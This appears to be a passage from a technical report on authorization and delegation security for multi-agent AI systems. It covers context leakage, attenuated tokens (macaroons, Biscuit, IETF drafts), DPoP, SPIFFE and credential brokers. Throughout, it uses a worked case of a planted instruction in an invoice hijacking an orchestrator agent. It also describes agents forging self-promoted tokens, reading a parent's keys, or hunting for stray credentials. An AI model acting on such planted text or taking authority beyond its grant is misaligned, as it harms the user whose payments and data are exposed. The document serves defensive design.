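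Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for the same effect in almost 173,000 cases where neither of two agents held the private value. They confirmed no case in which combining what the two had seen revealed it. The studies are compatible because Patil and colleagues designed their scenarios so that the secret followed from the pieces. Many of the values in Ogundoyin and Ikram's study were account numbers or dates of birth, which nobody can deduce from unrelated facts. Aggregation is more of a threat to secrets that can be inferred, such as a company being short of cash, than to identifiers.

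### What nobody can cancel

The authorization server can cancel P's token, which also disables any copies of it, but it can't take back information that an agent has already received. When Alice cancels the task at 17:10, her company's services can refuse D's next request, but D still has the invoices that C sent it at 17:05. They may also be in D's logs and long-term memory. Alice's company can ask the other company to delete them but can't check that it did.

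The harm depends on what passed through the context. Alice can change a leaked password, which makes every copy useless. She can repeat a lost restriction if P has not paid yet. She can withdraw an instruction if the withdrawal reaches the agents that inherited it before they act on it, but she cannot make an employee's illness secret again once it has been disclosed.

For instructions, Cai and colleagues propose a shared log in which the parent marks parts of its memory as withdrawn. A child would check the log before acting on anything it inherited. They note that this check is more reliable if the framework runs it, because a model may respond to the log unpredictably. The log would not erase anything, so it could stop P from obeying a withdrawn instruction but would leave private facts in P's memory.

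### What the remedies cost

Because information is so hard to take back, most remedies try to keep it from spreading. The results below come from different tests, so percentages can be compared only within a study.

| Measure | Study | What still got through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell agents to protect privacy | El Yagoubi and colleagues | 29% leakage between agents, down from 31% | No figure |
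| Mask unneeded fields in messages and memory | El Yagoubi and colleagues | 2.4%, down from 31.5% | Task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9% |
| Forbid all sharing of sensitive data | El Yagoubi and colleagues | No figure | Task success fell to 35–65% |
| Remove all sensitive data detected | Ogundoyin and Ikram | 28.3%, down from 96.7% | Only 20.5% of permitted disclosures arrived |
| Remove only what the recipient may not see | Ogundoyin and Ikram | 29.3%, down from 96.7% | 94.1% of permitted disclosures arrived |
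| Agents consider what the asker may be after | Patil and colleagues | 3–11% of sensitive queries | Success on harmless tasks was 53–62%, against 64–76% with plain reasoning |
| Agents vote, and one objection blocks the answer | Patil and colleagues | 10–14% of sensitive queries | Success on harmless tasks was 66–70% |

The simplest remedy is to give P a fresh context and a minimal brief. O would tell P the supplier, the amount and the account, and leave out the conversation, so P would see neither the password nor the stranger's email. The table suggests that a brief can be short with little effect on task success, but not empty, since most of the tasks that failed under masking legitimately required the agents to share information. A restriction is also easier to lose in a short brief, so Alice's limits should be in P's token as well as its prompt wherever a token can express them.

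Filtering by recipient looks much better than removing everything, though there is little evidence that it rarely interferes with legitimate tasks. The 94.1% figure comes from 303 permitted disclosures in ten scenarios, and it measures whether the data arrived, not whether the task succeeded. Nearly all the remaining leaks happened because the detector did not recognise the data. It missed far more diagnoses and internal notes than names, which is a problem because a diagnosis is harder to change than an account number.

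O could also pass references instead of copies. It would give C an invoice number, and C would use its own token to fetch the invoice from the company's service. Alice could then cut off access at any time before C fetched it. This method requires an extra lookup and one more permission. Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter does something similar by replacing an account number with an encrypted one in the same format, which only an agent with the key can decrypt. They did not measure how this replacement affects the quality of the work.

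Giving agents separate memories limits how far a planted instruction or a private fact can spread. Cai and colleagues suggest dividing the parent's memory into labelled segments and giving each child only those that its role allows. This works only if the labels are correct from the start, and they leave the problem of ensuring that for later work. Separation also keeps useful information from spreading. In the AutoGen layouts that needed an intermediate agent, 8.5% to 12.2% of the required hand-overs failed to pass the information on.

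In the voting defence, by contrast, Patil and colleagues give agents a shared history of queries and answers, because an agent can spot a dangerous combination of questions only if it knows what the others have already answered. That history itself brings together the answers that could be dangerous in combination.

Data labels are the most ambitious remedy, because they try to record the information graph as the agents work. The software around the model labels each piece of text with who may see it and whether it comes from a trusted source. Since nobody can tell which parts of its input a model used, a summary has to take the strictest labels of everything the model read. A label can therefore survive a paraphrase like the one that misled Claude Sonnet 4. An enforcement point checks the labels before a payment or an email goes out.

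But strict labels spread to everything. All of Alice's invoices come from outside her company, so every payment would carry an "untrusted" label, and she would have to approve each one herself. More selective labelling can help. Ogundoyin and Ikram report that FIDES, a system that tracks labels as agents run, blocked every policy violation in a standard set of prompt injection tests and caused fewer tasks to fail than a cruder version did. They also tried a cautious rule of their own, which withheld data from a permitted agent if that agent had any possible route to a forbidden one. It blocked 14 of 17 permitted disclosures, so they left it out of their filter and suggested tracking where data actually goes.

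## Narrowing authority at each hand-over

O can keep a password from P by leaving it out of the brief, but it can keep P's payments under $500 only if a service enforces that limit. O therefore needs a way to create a token for P that is weaker than O's own, and the payment service needs a way to check that the token is weaker.

### Comparing two permissions

To check attenuation, a service needs a rule for comparing any two permissions. Suppose a permission has five parts: a set of actions *A*, a set of targets *T*, a ceiling *m* on some number such as the size of a payment, an expiry time *e*, and the number *d* of times authority may still pass on. The child's permission is within the parent's, written *child ≤ parent*, if all of these hold:

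- *A(child) ⊆ A(parent)*
- *T(child) ⊆ T(parent)*
- *m(child) ≤ m(parent)*
- *e(child) ≤ e(parent)*
- *d(child) ≤ d(parent)*, and since each hand-over uses up one, in practice *d(child) ≤ d(parent) − 1*

Mathematicians call a relation like this a partial order. It is partial because some permissions can't be ranked against each other. R may read mail and P may make payments, and neither permission is within the other. The order is also transitive, so if C's permission is within P's and P's is within O's, then C's is within O's. If every link passes the service's check, the last token is therefore within the root grant. Checking only against the root grant would be weaker, because it would let D read the ledger, a permission that O holds but never passed on.

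Although omitting an action narrows a permission, omitting a limit widens it. If O's token has a $5,000 ceiling and P's has none, P's ceiling is effectively *m = ∞*. Because *∞ ≤ 5,000* is false, the missing limit must count as a violation. A badly written program might miss this by skipping the comparison because P's token has no ceiling. A child may safely have a ceiling where its parent had none.

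Software can also build the child's permission so that it never breaks the order. It takes the meet of what the parent has and what the child requests, which is the largest permission that lies within both:

*parent ∧ request = (A ∩ A′, T ∩ T′, min(m, m′), min(e, e′), min(d − 1, d′))*

The unmarked letters belong to the parent and the marked ones to the request. The intersection of two sets is contained in both, and the smaller of two numbers exceeds neither, so no request can produce more than the parent's permission. A request for $1 million against O's token yields $5,000, as does a request with no ceiling. However, the meet does not ensure that a request is sensible, so if O requests all of its own permissions for P, P gets them all.

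### Macaroons

A macaroon is a token that any holder can restrict further without asking anyone. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, most of them from Google, presented the design in *Macaroons* (2014). The design relies on HMAC, a standard function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key.

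The service that will receive the requests holds a secret root key *K*. It gives the macaroon an identifier and computes a first signature. Each restriction, called a caveat, produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

*s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)*

*sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)*

A macaroon contains the identifier, all the caveats and only the last signature. Suppose O holds one with the caveat "payment ≤ $5,000" and the signature *s₁*. To make a weaker one for P, O computes *s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "payment ≤ $500")*. O then gives P the identifier, both caveats and *s₂*, but not *s₁*.

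P can add a third caveat in the same way, because it has *s₂*. To remove the $500 caveat, it would have to present *s₁*, which it could get from *s₂* only by recovering an HMAC key. Changing the caveat to "$5,000" would also fail, because the payment service recomputes the whole chain from *K* and the edited text would produce a different final signature.

After checking the signature, the service tests every caveat against the request, and all of them must hold. If O adds "payment ≤ $6,000" to a macaroon that already contains "payment ≤ $5,000", the new caveat changes nothing. The service therefore enforces the meet of the parent's and child's authority without comparing the two. Madden (2024) pointed out, in a talk also called *Macaroons*, that a macaroon's effective expiry is the earliest of its original expiry and any that holders add later.

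A caveat can also require fresh proof from a different service. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a private image whose owner emails a link to a group. Whoever opens the link must first get proof of membership from the service that keeps the group's list. Alice's company could use such a caveat to require P to get approval from the company's accounts system before each payment.

The main drawback is that only a service with the root key can verify a macaroon. If Alice's mail and payment services keep separate keys, O needs a separate macaroon for each. If they share a key, each can forge macaroons for the other. A macaroon is also a bearer credential unless someone adds a caveat that ties it to a holder. Birgisson and colleagues wrote that macaroons have no real advantage over older systems such as SPKI/SDSI except efficiency and ease of adoption.

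### Public keys and servers

Ellison, Rivest and others set out SPKI/SDSI, a system of public-key certificates, in a 1999 internet specification. The signer of a certificate uses a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key but cannot use that key to forge one. The system gave authority directly to keys, limited a chain of certificates to the period when all of them were valid, and narrowed authority along the chain. These features make up most of what the new agent drafts do. Birgisson and colleagues observed that such certificates had seen little use in cloud services, and suggested this was possibly because of cost, complexity and the need for coordination.

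Biscuit, a token format now hosted by the Eclipse Foundation, combines macaroon-style narrowing with public keys. A Biscuit token is a series of signed blocks, of which the first lists the holder's rights and later ones add checks that reduce them. An unsealed token includes a secret key that can sign one more block. When O adds a block for P, the software signs it with that key and generates a new key pair for the next block. P receives the new secret key but not the old one, so it can add a block but cannot replace O's. O can also seal the token, which prevents any further narrowing. Any service with the issuer's public key can verify the token, including one at D's company.

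Token exchange instead leaves the narrowing to the authorization server. O sends its token to the server and gets a weaker one back for P. The server can consult current records, so it can refuse the exchange if Alice has just cancelled the task. But every hand-over then needs a working connection to the server, and the payment service has to trust that the server narrowed the authority correctly. The standard allows a token to list the agents that acted earlier, but Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that this list identifies the agents without giving the limits applied at each step.

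### The hand-over from O to P, step by step

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes putting the partial order into ordinary OAuth tokens. Each agent in a chain gets its own signed token, and a service checks the whole chain without contacting the authorization server. Asor, who works for the company Attenu, posted the draft on 27 August 2026 and revised it in September.

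Every token except the root contains a parent hash, a fingerprint of the parent token's exact contents. Changing even one character of the parent would change its fingerprint, so a child token matches only one parent.

Suppose O hands the payments to P at 17:00. Alice's grant allows payments to any of 40 approved suppliers, and 12 of them sent invoices in March. Her $5,000 limit applies to the total, which a token alone cannot enforce because someone has to add up the payments. The token can still limit each payment to $5,000.

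| | O's token | O's request for P | P's token (the meet) | A token that breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Read mail, read ledger, pay | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Mail folder | "invoices" | – | "invoices" | "invoices" |
| Payees | 40 suppliers | 12 suppliers | 12 suppliers | 12 suppliers |
| Largest payment | $5,000 | $500 | $500 | $6,000 |
| Expiry | 18:00 | 17:30 | 17:30 | 19:00 |
| Most tokens in the chain | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

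P's token has to repeat the limit on mail folders even though P cannot read mail, because under Asor's rules a child must keep every limit its parent has.

At 17:05 P asks the payment service to pay a listed supplier $400, and presents both O's token and its own. The service goes through eight steps and refuses the request at the first failure:

1. It checks the signature on each token. O's token, the root of the chain, must have a signature from a key that the service already trusts.
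2. It computes the fingerprint of O's token and compares it with the parent hash in P's.
3. It checks the positions. O's token must be number 0 and P's number 1, and the last number must be below 3.
4. It compares P's permission with O's. The action and payees are subsets, $500 is below $5,000, and 17:30 is before 18:00.
5. It checks that neither token has expired and that no expiry is later than the one before it.
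6. It checks P's proof that it holds the private key to which its token is tied.
7. It looks up both tokens in a stored list of revoked tokens.
8. It compares the payment itself with P's token. A payment of $400 to a listed supplier is within it, so the payment goes ahead.

Suppose a planted instruction leads O to sign the token in the last column, with a $6,000 ceiling and a 19:00 expiry. The signatures are valid, the parent hash matches and the positions are right, but the service refuses the token at step 4 because $6,000 exceeds the $5,000 limit. The later expiry alone would also have caused a refusal, as would omitting the ceiling. If O had used software that computes the meet, P would have received a valid token for $5,000 until 18:00. In either case, no payment above $5,000 can go through.

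The stranger's $450 invoice still passes all eight steps. Asor correctly writes that planted text cannot make a child agent use authority its parent lacked, but this does not help when the parent's authority covers the payment.

### Who signed the child's token?

Asor's first step specifies which key must sign the root token but not which key must sign a child token. P has a full copy of O's token because it must present that token with every request. P could therefore write itself a new child token with O's full $5,000 ceiling, add the correct parent hash, tie the token to its own key and sign it with that key. If the service accepted any valid signature at step 1, the new token would also pass the remaining steps. An implementer may well add the missing check, but neither version of the draft requires it.

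An earlier draft by Niyikiza (2026), *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, closes this gap by requiring the parent token's holder to sign the child token. P cannot sign as O, so it cannot promote itself. The two drafts are otherwise similar, and Asor intends them to converge, but they differ in ways that would matter to anyone who mixed them.

| | Asor | Niyikiza |
|---|---|---|
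| Key that must sign a child token | Not specified | The parent holder's key |
| What a limit applies to | The permission as a whole | One argument of one tool |
| Child adds a limit that its parent lacks | Allowed | Allowed if the parent set no limits on that tool |
| Meaning of a maximum depth of 3 | Three tokens, including the root | Four tokens, including the root |
| Parent lowers the maximum depth for its child | No step enforces the lower number | The lower number applies |
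| Revocation | Stored list of revoked tokens | Outside the draft |

Both drafts use the same field name for the maximum depth, so a chain that is valid under one could be one token too long under the other.

Niyikiza's rule on new limits follows from a strict treatment of arguments. Once a token limits any argument of a tool, the service must reject any call that includes an argument the token does not name or omits one it does. Suppose O's token limits only the amount and payee of a payment. If P's token also limited the currency, P would have to specify a currency in every payment, which O's token forbids. Even with the extra limit, P's token would permit only calls that O's token does not. To leave room for a later limit, the issuer has to name the argument from the start and allow it any value.

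Some limits are hard to compare. If O may pay "one of these 12 suppliers" and P's token allows "anyone except Acme", P's token is wider, because it also lets P pay parties not on O's list. Niyikiza requires services to refuse any pair of limits that the rules do not explicitly allow. This will block some harmless tokens but should never let a wider one through. Niyikiza says the comparison rules are new, unlike the cryptography, and is still checking them with formal methods. A search of cases with up to eight limits and eight values found no counterexample, which is encouraging but does not prove the rules correct.

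Niyikiza also gives the clearest reason for the parent hash. Suppose O holds one token for the March invoices and another for April's, both tied to the same key, and Alice cancels the March task at 17:10. P's March token should now fail, because its parent is on the revoked list. Without the hash, P could present it under O's April token, and every signature would still be valid. The hash prevents this because the fingerprint in P's token doesn't match the April token's, so the service refuses the request.

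Both drafts are individual submissions, not standards. People can post such drafts without a working group's approval, and they lapse after six months unless renewed. Asor's latest version is from September 2026 and expires on 7 March 2027. Niyikiza's is from 15 June 2026 and expires on 17 December 2026, and the Internet Engineering Task Force's tracker shows no publication stream for it. Niyikiza's company, Tenuo, has a working implementation. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026), a draft that expires on 6 March 2027, proposes another chain in which the service checks every link. The draft by Liu and colleagues expires on 8 December 2026. According to *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a draft for a server-based alternative, several dozen individual drafts now deal with agent identity or delegation. The OAuth working group only formally took on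 agents acting for users in June 2026, so it is too early to say which design will last.

### Measurements from the Agent Identity Protocol

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) reports measurements of a similar design, the Agent Identity Protocol, released in March 2026. The protocol uses Biscuit tokens for delegation chains and adds a way to identify agents and to send the tokens over MCP and other protocols. Each hand-over must also include a short description of its purpose.

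A token for a single step takes 356 bytes. Each hand-over adds 340–380 bytes, so a chain with five hand-overs stays under 2.5 kilobytes and fits in an ordinary web request's header. Niyikiza expects each token to take 1–4 kilobytes and therefore recommends sending chains in the body of the request.

The checks are fast. Over HTTP, the single-step token added 0.22 milliseconds to an MCP tool call that took 0.30 milliseconds without authentication. In a run with two agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating, narrowing and verifying the tokens took 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2,750, or less than 0.1%. The model calls took nearly all the rest.

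These tests were small. Everything except the model calls ran on one computer, and the two-agent figure is an average of ten runs. Prakash timed the protocol only against no authentication and left a comparison with a real OAuth setup for future work. The results therefore show that the cryptography adds little time, but not how much time an agent saves by not having to contact an authorization server, which is one of the main arguments for the design.

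Prakash also made 600 attack attempts, 100 each of six kinds, and the protocol rejected all of them:

| Attack | Agent Identity Protocol | Plain signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a tool outside the delegated scope | Rejected | Rejected |
| Passing authority on too many times | Rejected | Accepted |
| Using an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Using a token signed with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
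| Leaving the purpose of a hand-over blank | Rejected | Accepted |
| Altering a token | Rejected | Rejected |

A system with no authentication accepted everything, as expected. The comparison with plain signed tokens is not very informative either, because those tokens have no field for depth or purpose and so could not have passed those two tests. A blank purpose is also a weak test of record-keeping, since an attacker could type any word. The rules are fixed, so running each attack 100 times adds little to running it once. The protocol also rejected a separate set of 100 attempts to widen a child's scope, budget or expiry, which test attenuation more directly. None of the tests involved a hijacked model misusing a permission it legitimately held, which Prakash places outside the protocol's scope.

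### The parent keeps its token

Narrowing creates a new token but does not cancel the old one. After O gives P a $500 token, O still has its own $5,000 token, and anyone who hijacks O can use all of it. Asor's draft lists this among its security considerations and gives three remedies: short lifetimes, binding tokens to the holder's key, and revocation.

Neil Madden raised a related objection in a June 2026 mailing-list exchange with Niki Niyikiza. When O adds a caveat to a macaroon, the copy that P receives no longer contains O's signature, so P cannot recover the broader token. In Niyikiza's design, P receives O's whole token, and Madden asked what would stop P from using it. Niyikiza answered that P would also need O's private key, and that the parent token stays valid on purpose because an orchestrator often makes several child tokens while continuing its own work.

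The answer is sound as long as agents do not share private keys, an assumption Niyikiza states. Coding agents may not satisfy it, because a sub-agent that can run shell commands may be able to read its parent's environment variables. If O's key is in one of those, P can act as O. A macaroon would then be safer, provided P could not also get O's copy of it.

C works for both R and P. Niyikiza's rules check each request against a single path from the root, so C would hold one token from each parent and choose which to present. Each token is within its parent's authority, but together they may allow more than either parent could do alone. In Alice's case, the two tokens together are still within O's authority. If C also worked for another customer, no single grant would cover everything it could do.

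### Turning a task into permissions

Suppose the mail service has only one permission, "email", which covers reading, sending and deleting messages in every folder. O's and R's tokens both contain "email". Every set is a subset of itself, so R's token passes all the checks even though its authority is no narrower than O's. The partial order guarantees that authority never grows, but how far it can shrink depends on how finely the service divides its permissions.

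Adding a finer limit to the token helps only if the service understands it. Asor requires a service to refuse any request whose token contains an unfamiliar type of limit. This is safe, but R's limited token may be useless at an older mail service. The draft has no rule for a familiar type of limit on an unfamiliar quantity, such as a maximum for "payment_usd" at a service that calls the same thing "amount", so a careless service might ignore the limit. Niyikiza's draft covers this case by requiring the service to refuse a call that lacks an argument the token limits.

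Even a limit that the service can interpret may allow more than it appears to. One of Asor's limits requires a value to begin with certain text, so if R may read folders that begin with "/invoices", it may also read "/invoices-private". Asor's rules for action names avoid this by comparing whole segments, so "crm.\*" covers "crm.read" but not "crmx.read". Niyikiza leaves folder paths out of the basic rules and shows how an extension could compare them safely. The tool also has to match the name in the token to the correct real-world entity. If a stranger changes the bank account on file for a listed supplier, a payment to that supplier still satisfies the token.

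Someone also has to translate "settle the March invoices" into actions, payees and amounts. Alice knows what she wants but probably not what the payment service calls it. O can look up the names, but O is a model that acts on text from strangers. Niyikiza leaves it to each organisation to decide which permissions a requester may have. The draft also includes a warning that a hijacked agent can narrow authority in ways that suit an attacker. For example, a hijacked O could give P a token that allows payments only to the supplier named in a stranger's message. The token would be narrower than O's and would pass every check.

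Limits that are too tight also cause problems. If Alice's maximum depth stops P from making a token for C, P may share its own token instead, and Niyikiza warns issuers about this. Where possible, it would be more reliable for ordinary code to set the limits instead of the model. Code at Alice's company could build P's payee list and ceilings from purchase orders, with a separate short-lived token for each payment. The stranger's $450 invoice would then fail unless it matched an order, but someone at the company would have to keep the orders complete and write the code that reads them.

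## Tying a credential to one agent and one service

If P's $500 token were a bearer token, anyone who found a copy in a log could make the same payments until 17:30, and the payment service would record them as P's. Holder binding prevents this by tying the token to a key that only P has. Audience restriction limits the damage by making the token work only at the payment service.

### An identity for each sub-agent

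If R and P both logged in as O, their tokens could still have different limits, but the two agents would be as hard to tell apart, or to cut off separately, as agents that share one token. The authorization server also couldn't tie a token to P alone, because R would have the same login credentials.

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, linked to the identity of the person or system operating them. The link matters because an investigator would learn little from the name "P" without Alice's. The post says that people often give their own passwords to agents, and warns that this leaves gaps in accountability. The gaps are most serious in areas such as finance and health, where nobody should be able to deny a transaction later.

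### What a workload identity proves

A workload is a running program, and a workload identity is a name for it that other systems can verify. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for such names. P's name would combine the company's domain with a path such as "agents/payer".

A newly started program has a problem, because it seems to need a secret to prove that it should receive a secret. SPIRE, an open-source implementation of SPIFFE, solves this by examining the program from outside:

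1. An administrator registers a rule, for example that a program started from a certain software image under a certain user account is "agents/payer".
2. A helper on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is running on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
3. P starts and contacts the helper without a password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and what it was started from.
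4. If the answers match the rule, P gets a private key and a short-lived certificate containing its name. The helper replaces the certificate before it expires.

The certificate shows that the program registered as the payer is running on a known machine. It doesn't show what P's model has read or is trying to do, so it stays valid even if a stranger's message hijacks P.

It may not even show which model P uses. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, a July internet draft, notes that an agent's credential still works after its operator swaps the model. The protocol lets agents state their model, but nothing verifies the statement, and Sweeney recommends treating it as advisory. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, in which an agent's identity depends on signatures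 of its current code and model, and services check them at every critical operation. These checks would detect a swapped model but not a planted instruction, which changes neither the code nor the model.

Workload identity also depends on how the agents are divided into processes. If O runs R and P inside its own process, the operating system treats them as one program, and all three get the same certificate. Alice's company would have to run them in separate processes or rely on the agent framework to keep them apart.

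Sweeney objects that an administrator has to set up SPIFFE in advance, whereas orchestrators create agents on demand. In the draft, each agent generates its own key pair when it starts, and its name is computed from the public key. The server must not reject a name just because it is new. This suits short-lived agents, but the name proves only that the key is the same one used before, and D could create a thousand such names. The server may therefore require the user to approve particular agents or their operators before it issues any tokens.

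### A signature on every request

Once P has a key, the authorization server can issue a token that works only together with that key. The OAuth standard Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which Fett, Campbell and colleagues published in 2023, works as follows:

1. P generates a private key and a public key, and keeps the private one.
2. P asks the authorization server for a token and signs a statement with the private key. The server issues a token containing a fingerprint of the public key.
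3. To make a payment at 17:05, P signs a new statement, called a proof. It contains the public key, the type and address of the request, the time, an identifier that P uses only once, and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The payment service checks the signature with the public key, and checks that this key's fingerprint matches the one in the token.
5. The service checks that the proof is recent and belongs to this token and this request. It can also remember identifiers and refuse any that it has seen before.

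An attacker who copies only the token fails at step 4, because a proof signed with any other key has the wrong fingerprint. Copying an old proof as well doesn't help much, because the proof soon expires and works for only one type of request to one address. An attacker with brief access to P could have it sign proofs for later use, so a service can also require each proof to include a random value that the service has just supplied.

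The proof does not cover the request body, which would normally contain the payee and amount. Encryption protects these in transit, but a proxy that decrypts and forwards P's traffic could change them without invalidating the proof.

Mutual TLS achieves the same binding through the connection. TLS is the encryption behind secure websites, and normally only the server presents a certificate. With mutual TLS, P presents one too and proves that it has the matching private key. The token contains a fingerprint of P's certificate, which the payment service compares with the certificate on the connection. P does not have to sign each request separately, and it can use a SPIFFE certificate. Because the token is tied to the certificate itself, P needs a new token whenever SPIRE replaces the certificate. A proxy that ends the encrypted connection also has to pass the certificate's details to the service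 in a trustworthy way.

Both methods fail if other agents can get at the private key, which a sub-agent with shell access may be able to do. NIST recommends DPoP as a defence against many kinds of token theft, but notes that organisations often leave credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs. A private key stored there would be just as exposed.

### A token for one service

Holder binding limits who can use a token, and audience restriction limits which service can accept it. The authorization server writes the name of the intended service into the token, and every other service has to refuse it.

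Suppose R searches the mail through an MCP server run by an outside firm and has to send that server a token with each call. If this is a bearer token that the mail service also accepts, the firm can use it to read everything R can read, at any time. If the token names only the MCP server, the mail service will refuse it.

MCP's authorization rules therefore require a server to reject any token that was not issued for it. They also forbid token passthrough, in which a server passes a token it has received on to another service. If the MCP server needs to reach the mail service, it must get a separate token as a client of that service.

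The ban also protects against servers that forward any token without checking it, since a thief could easily use stolen tokens through them. Passthrough makes the MCP server's requests look like R's own, so the mail service may apply R's limits to them or log them under R's name.

The ban leaves open what authority the MCP server should use instead. The server could use token exchange to trade R's token for a mail token with the same limits. It could also use a single powerful account of its own for all its customers, which would satisfy the ban but put the server in the position of Hardy's compiler. R could ask for a message that R has no right to see, and the mail service would provide it because the server has access.

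Audience restriction also depends on how a company names its services. If the ledger and the payment system both accept tokens addressed to "finance", a token for one works at the other. The name doesn't restrict what the token can be used to do, so P's token still needs its limits on payees and amounts.

### A broker that keeps the secret

Many services accept only ordinary bearer tokens or fixed keys, so P cannot use DPoP with them. Instead, a broker can keep the secret and make the calls itself. The proxy that handles git credentials for Claude Code on the web works this way, and Sweeney's draft extends the idea to any service and to chains of agents.

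Alice first connects her accounts to what Sweeney calls a delegation server, which stores the account tokens in a vault. She also sets rules for which requests need her approval. P proves its identity with its key and asks for permission for a specific action. If the rules or Alice allow it, P gets a delegation token that lists the permitted operations, the resources they apply to, and limits such as a maximum number of calls. Sweeney recommends a lifetime of 15 minutes and forbids more than an hour. The delegation token refers to the stored account token by an arbitrary label, so P never sees the account token.

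To pay a supplier, P sends the delegation server this token, a DPoP proof and the details of the payment. The server checks the token, the proof and the requested operation, in that order. It then takes Alice's credential from the vault, uses it to call the payment service and sends P only the response. The payment service needs no changes, because it receives the kind of token it already accepts.

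Sweeney writes that this leaves a compromised agent with nothing to steal, which is true of the secrets in the vault. But an agent can come across other secrets. If R has permission to read Alice's whole mailbox, it can read any password reset link in it. As Sweeney acknowledges, a hijacked P can also still use the broker for anything its delegation token allows.

The broker holds every user's credentials, which makes it an attractive target, and no agent can work while it is down. The payment service receives only Alice's credential, so anyone who wants to know which agent made a payment has to check the broker's records. Sweeney plans a later version in which services that support the protocol would receive a token naming the agent and its limits, and P could call them directly.

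In return, the broker can react quickly because every call passes through it. The draft requires the broker to disable a revoked token within one second and all tokens derived from that token within five seconds. Implementations may not meet these limits in practice.

The draft is an individual submission that expires on 29 January 2027. One of its competitors, a proposal by Zhu, gives agents long-lived "refresh tokens" that they can use to get new access tokens while the user is offline. Sweeney presents the two as opposite answers to whether an agent should hold a long-lived credential. The broker looks safer for agents that read strangers' messages, provided the company can protect and maintain it.

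### Advice from NIST and products from cloud companies

NIST's August post argues that much of what agents need already exists. For use within companies, it points to OAuth and SPIFFE, and says organisations can issue short-lived, tightly limited tokens for a single audience. Agents on a user's computer should run in a sandbox or a similarly restricted environment, because an agent with the user's account can impersonate the user. The post suggests that organisations start by comparing their current practice with existing standards.

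It also warns against relying too much on human approval. Attackers sometimes send a user repeated login prompts until the user accepts one, and an agent that keeps asking Alice for permission could similarly train her to click "allow". An agent might even ask her for a password, which MCP's rules warn against.

Consumer agents are harder to deal with because a shop has little control over the agents its customers use, and may be unable to tell an agent from a customer if the customer has given it their password. NIST reports that work on separate login credentials for agents is at an early stage, and expects password sharing to continue unless the secure method is also easy to use.

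In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. In October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) continued the series on agents, whose August post had promised a second instalment on design principles.

The large cloud companies began to offer separate identities for agents in 2025. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents their own entries in a company's directory, where administrators already manage employees and applications. Google's Agent Engine can give an agent a SPIFFE name and tie its access tokens to a certificate. Amazon's AgentCore Identity gives each agent a workload identity and stores users' tokens for outside services in a vault. Unlike Sweeney's broker, which makes the call itself, Amazon's vault gives the token to the agent's code when the code needs it. A sub-agent that can inspect that code's memory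 or logs might therefore still find the token.

### Karp's objection to blocking delegation

In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, Karp (2026), a long-standing advocate of capabilities, argues against forbidding P to pass on its authority when a token is tied to P. Karp objects to flags that forbid delegation, limits on how many times authority may be passed on, and restrictions on who may use it.

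He argues that such rules require the issuer to know how the recipient's business works. A maximum depth of three may be enough until the recipient adds a security check that needs one more hand-over. A list of permitted recipients may stop working when the company reorganises.

His other main argument is that a ban can make a system less secure. Suppose someone who may both query and update a database has reached the maximum depth and wants to run a query with a program they only half trust. It would be safest to give the program a token for queries alone, but the limit prevents this. They may be tempted to hand over their own credential instead, and the program could then change the database in their name. The logs would also no longer show who did what, because both would be using the same credential.

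Karp adds that even someone who can't share a credential can relay requests. DPoP doesn't prevent this either. Suppose P's token is tied to P's key and forbids delegation, but C needs to know whether a payment went through. C asks P, which signs the request and sends C the answer. Every check succeeds, and the payment service can't detect that C was involved. Holder binding stops someone who has copied P's token from using it without P's help, but it doesn't stop P from relaying requests for others.

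Relaying is still better than sharing the key. P can refuse a request or stop relaying at any time, and every request carries P's signature, so P is at least answerable for it. If P gives C the key, P loses control of what C does with it.

Karp supports his case with experience from consulting and gives no figures. His examples involve people who work around rules to get their jobs done, but his objection seems to apply to agents too. NIST warns that agents may look for stray credentials when their own access falls short, and Niyikiza expects agents to share tokens if a depth limit stops them from making new ones.

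His weaker alternative is to replace the ban with a request, "Please do not delegate", and ask anyone who ignores it to give a reason, so that the logs show where the policy needs to change. This could work well for employees and for agents that have not been hijacked. But a hijacked P could make up a reason, and the log entry would come too late to stop a payment. A strict ban makes more sense for payments than for looking up an invoice's status, but even for payments there needs to be a permitted way to get legitimate work done.

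Holder binding still allows delegation. P can ask for a new token that works only with C's key and only lets C look up payments. P's key stays private, C's requests appear under C's name, and the company can cut off C without cutting off P. Sweeney's and Niyikiza's protocols both allow this kind of narrowed delegation. It would also solve Karp's database problem, as long as the person had not reached the maximum depth.

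That condition means Karp's criticism of depth limits still stands. Sweeney recommends a maximum of five, so the agent at the end of a full chain would have the same reason to share its key. Another rule in the draft could cause trouble sooner, because it requires a child's permission to be a strict subset of its parent's, meaning smaller in at least one respect. If C may read one invoice and D needs to read the same one, C cannot pass on an identical permission. It would have to remove something D doesn't need, such as the last minute before the token expires. Allowing equal permissions would be just as safe, because D still could not do anything that C could not.

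## Recording who acted for whom

P now has its own key and name, and a token with a $500 cap, so the payment service can tell P from O and R. This helps an investigator only if the service also records whom P was acting for. If P pays a listed supplier $400 at 17:05, the log entry depends on the kind of token P used.

| | Impersonation | P's own account | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person whose authority P used | Alice | – | Alice |
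| Agent that made the payment | – | P | P |
| Agent that acted earlier | – | – | O |

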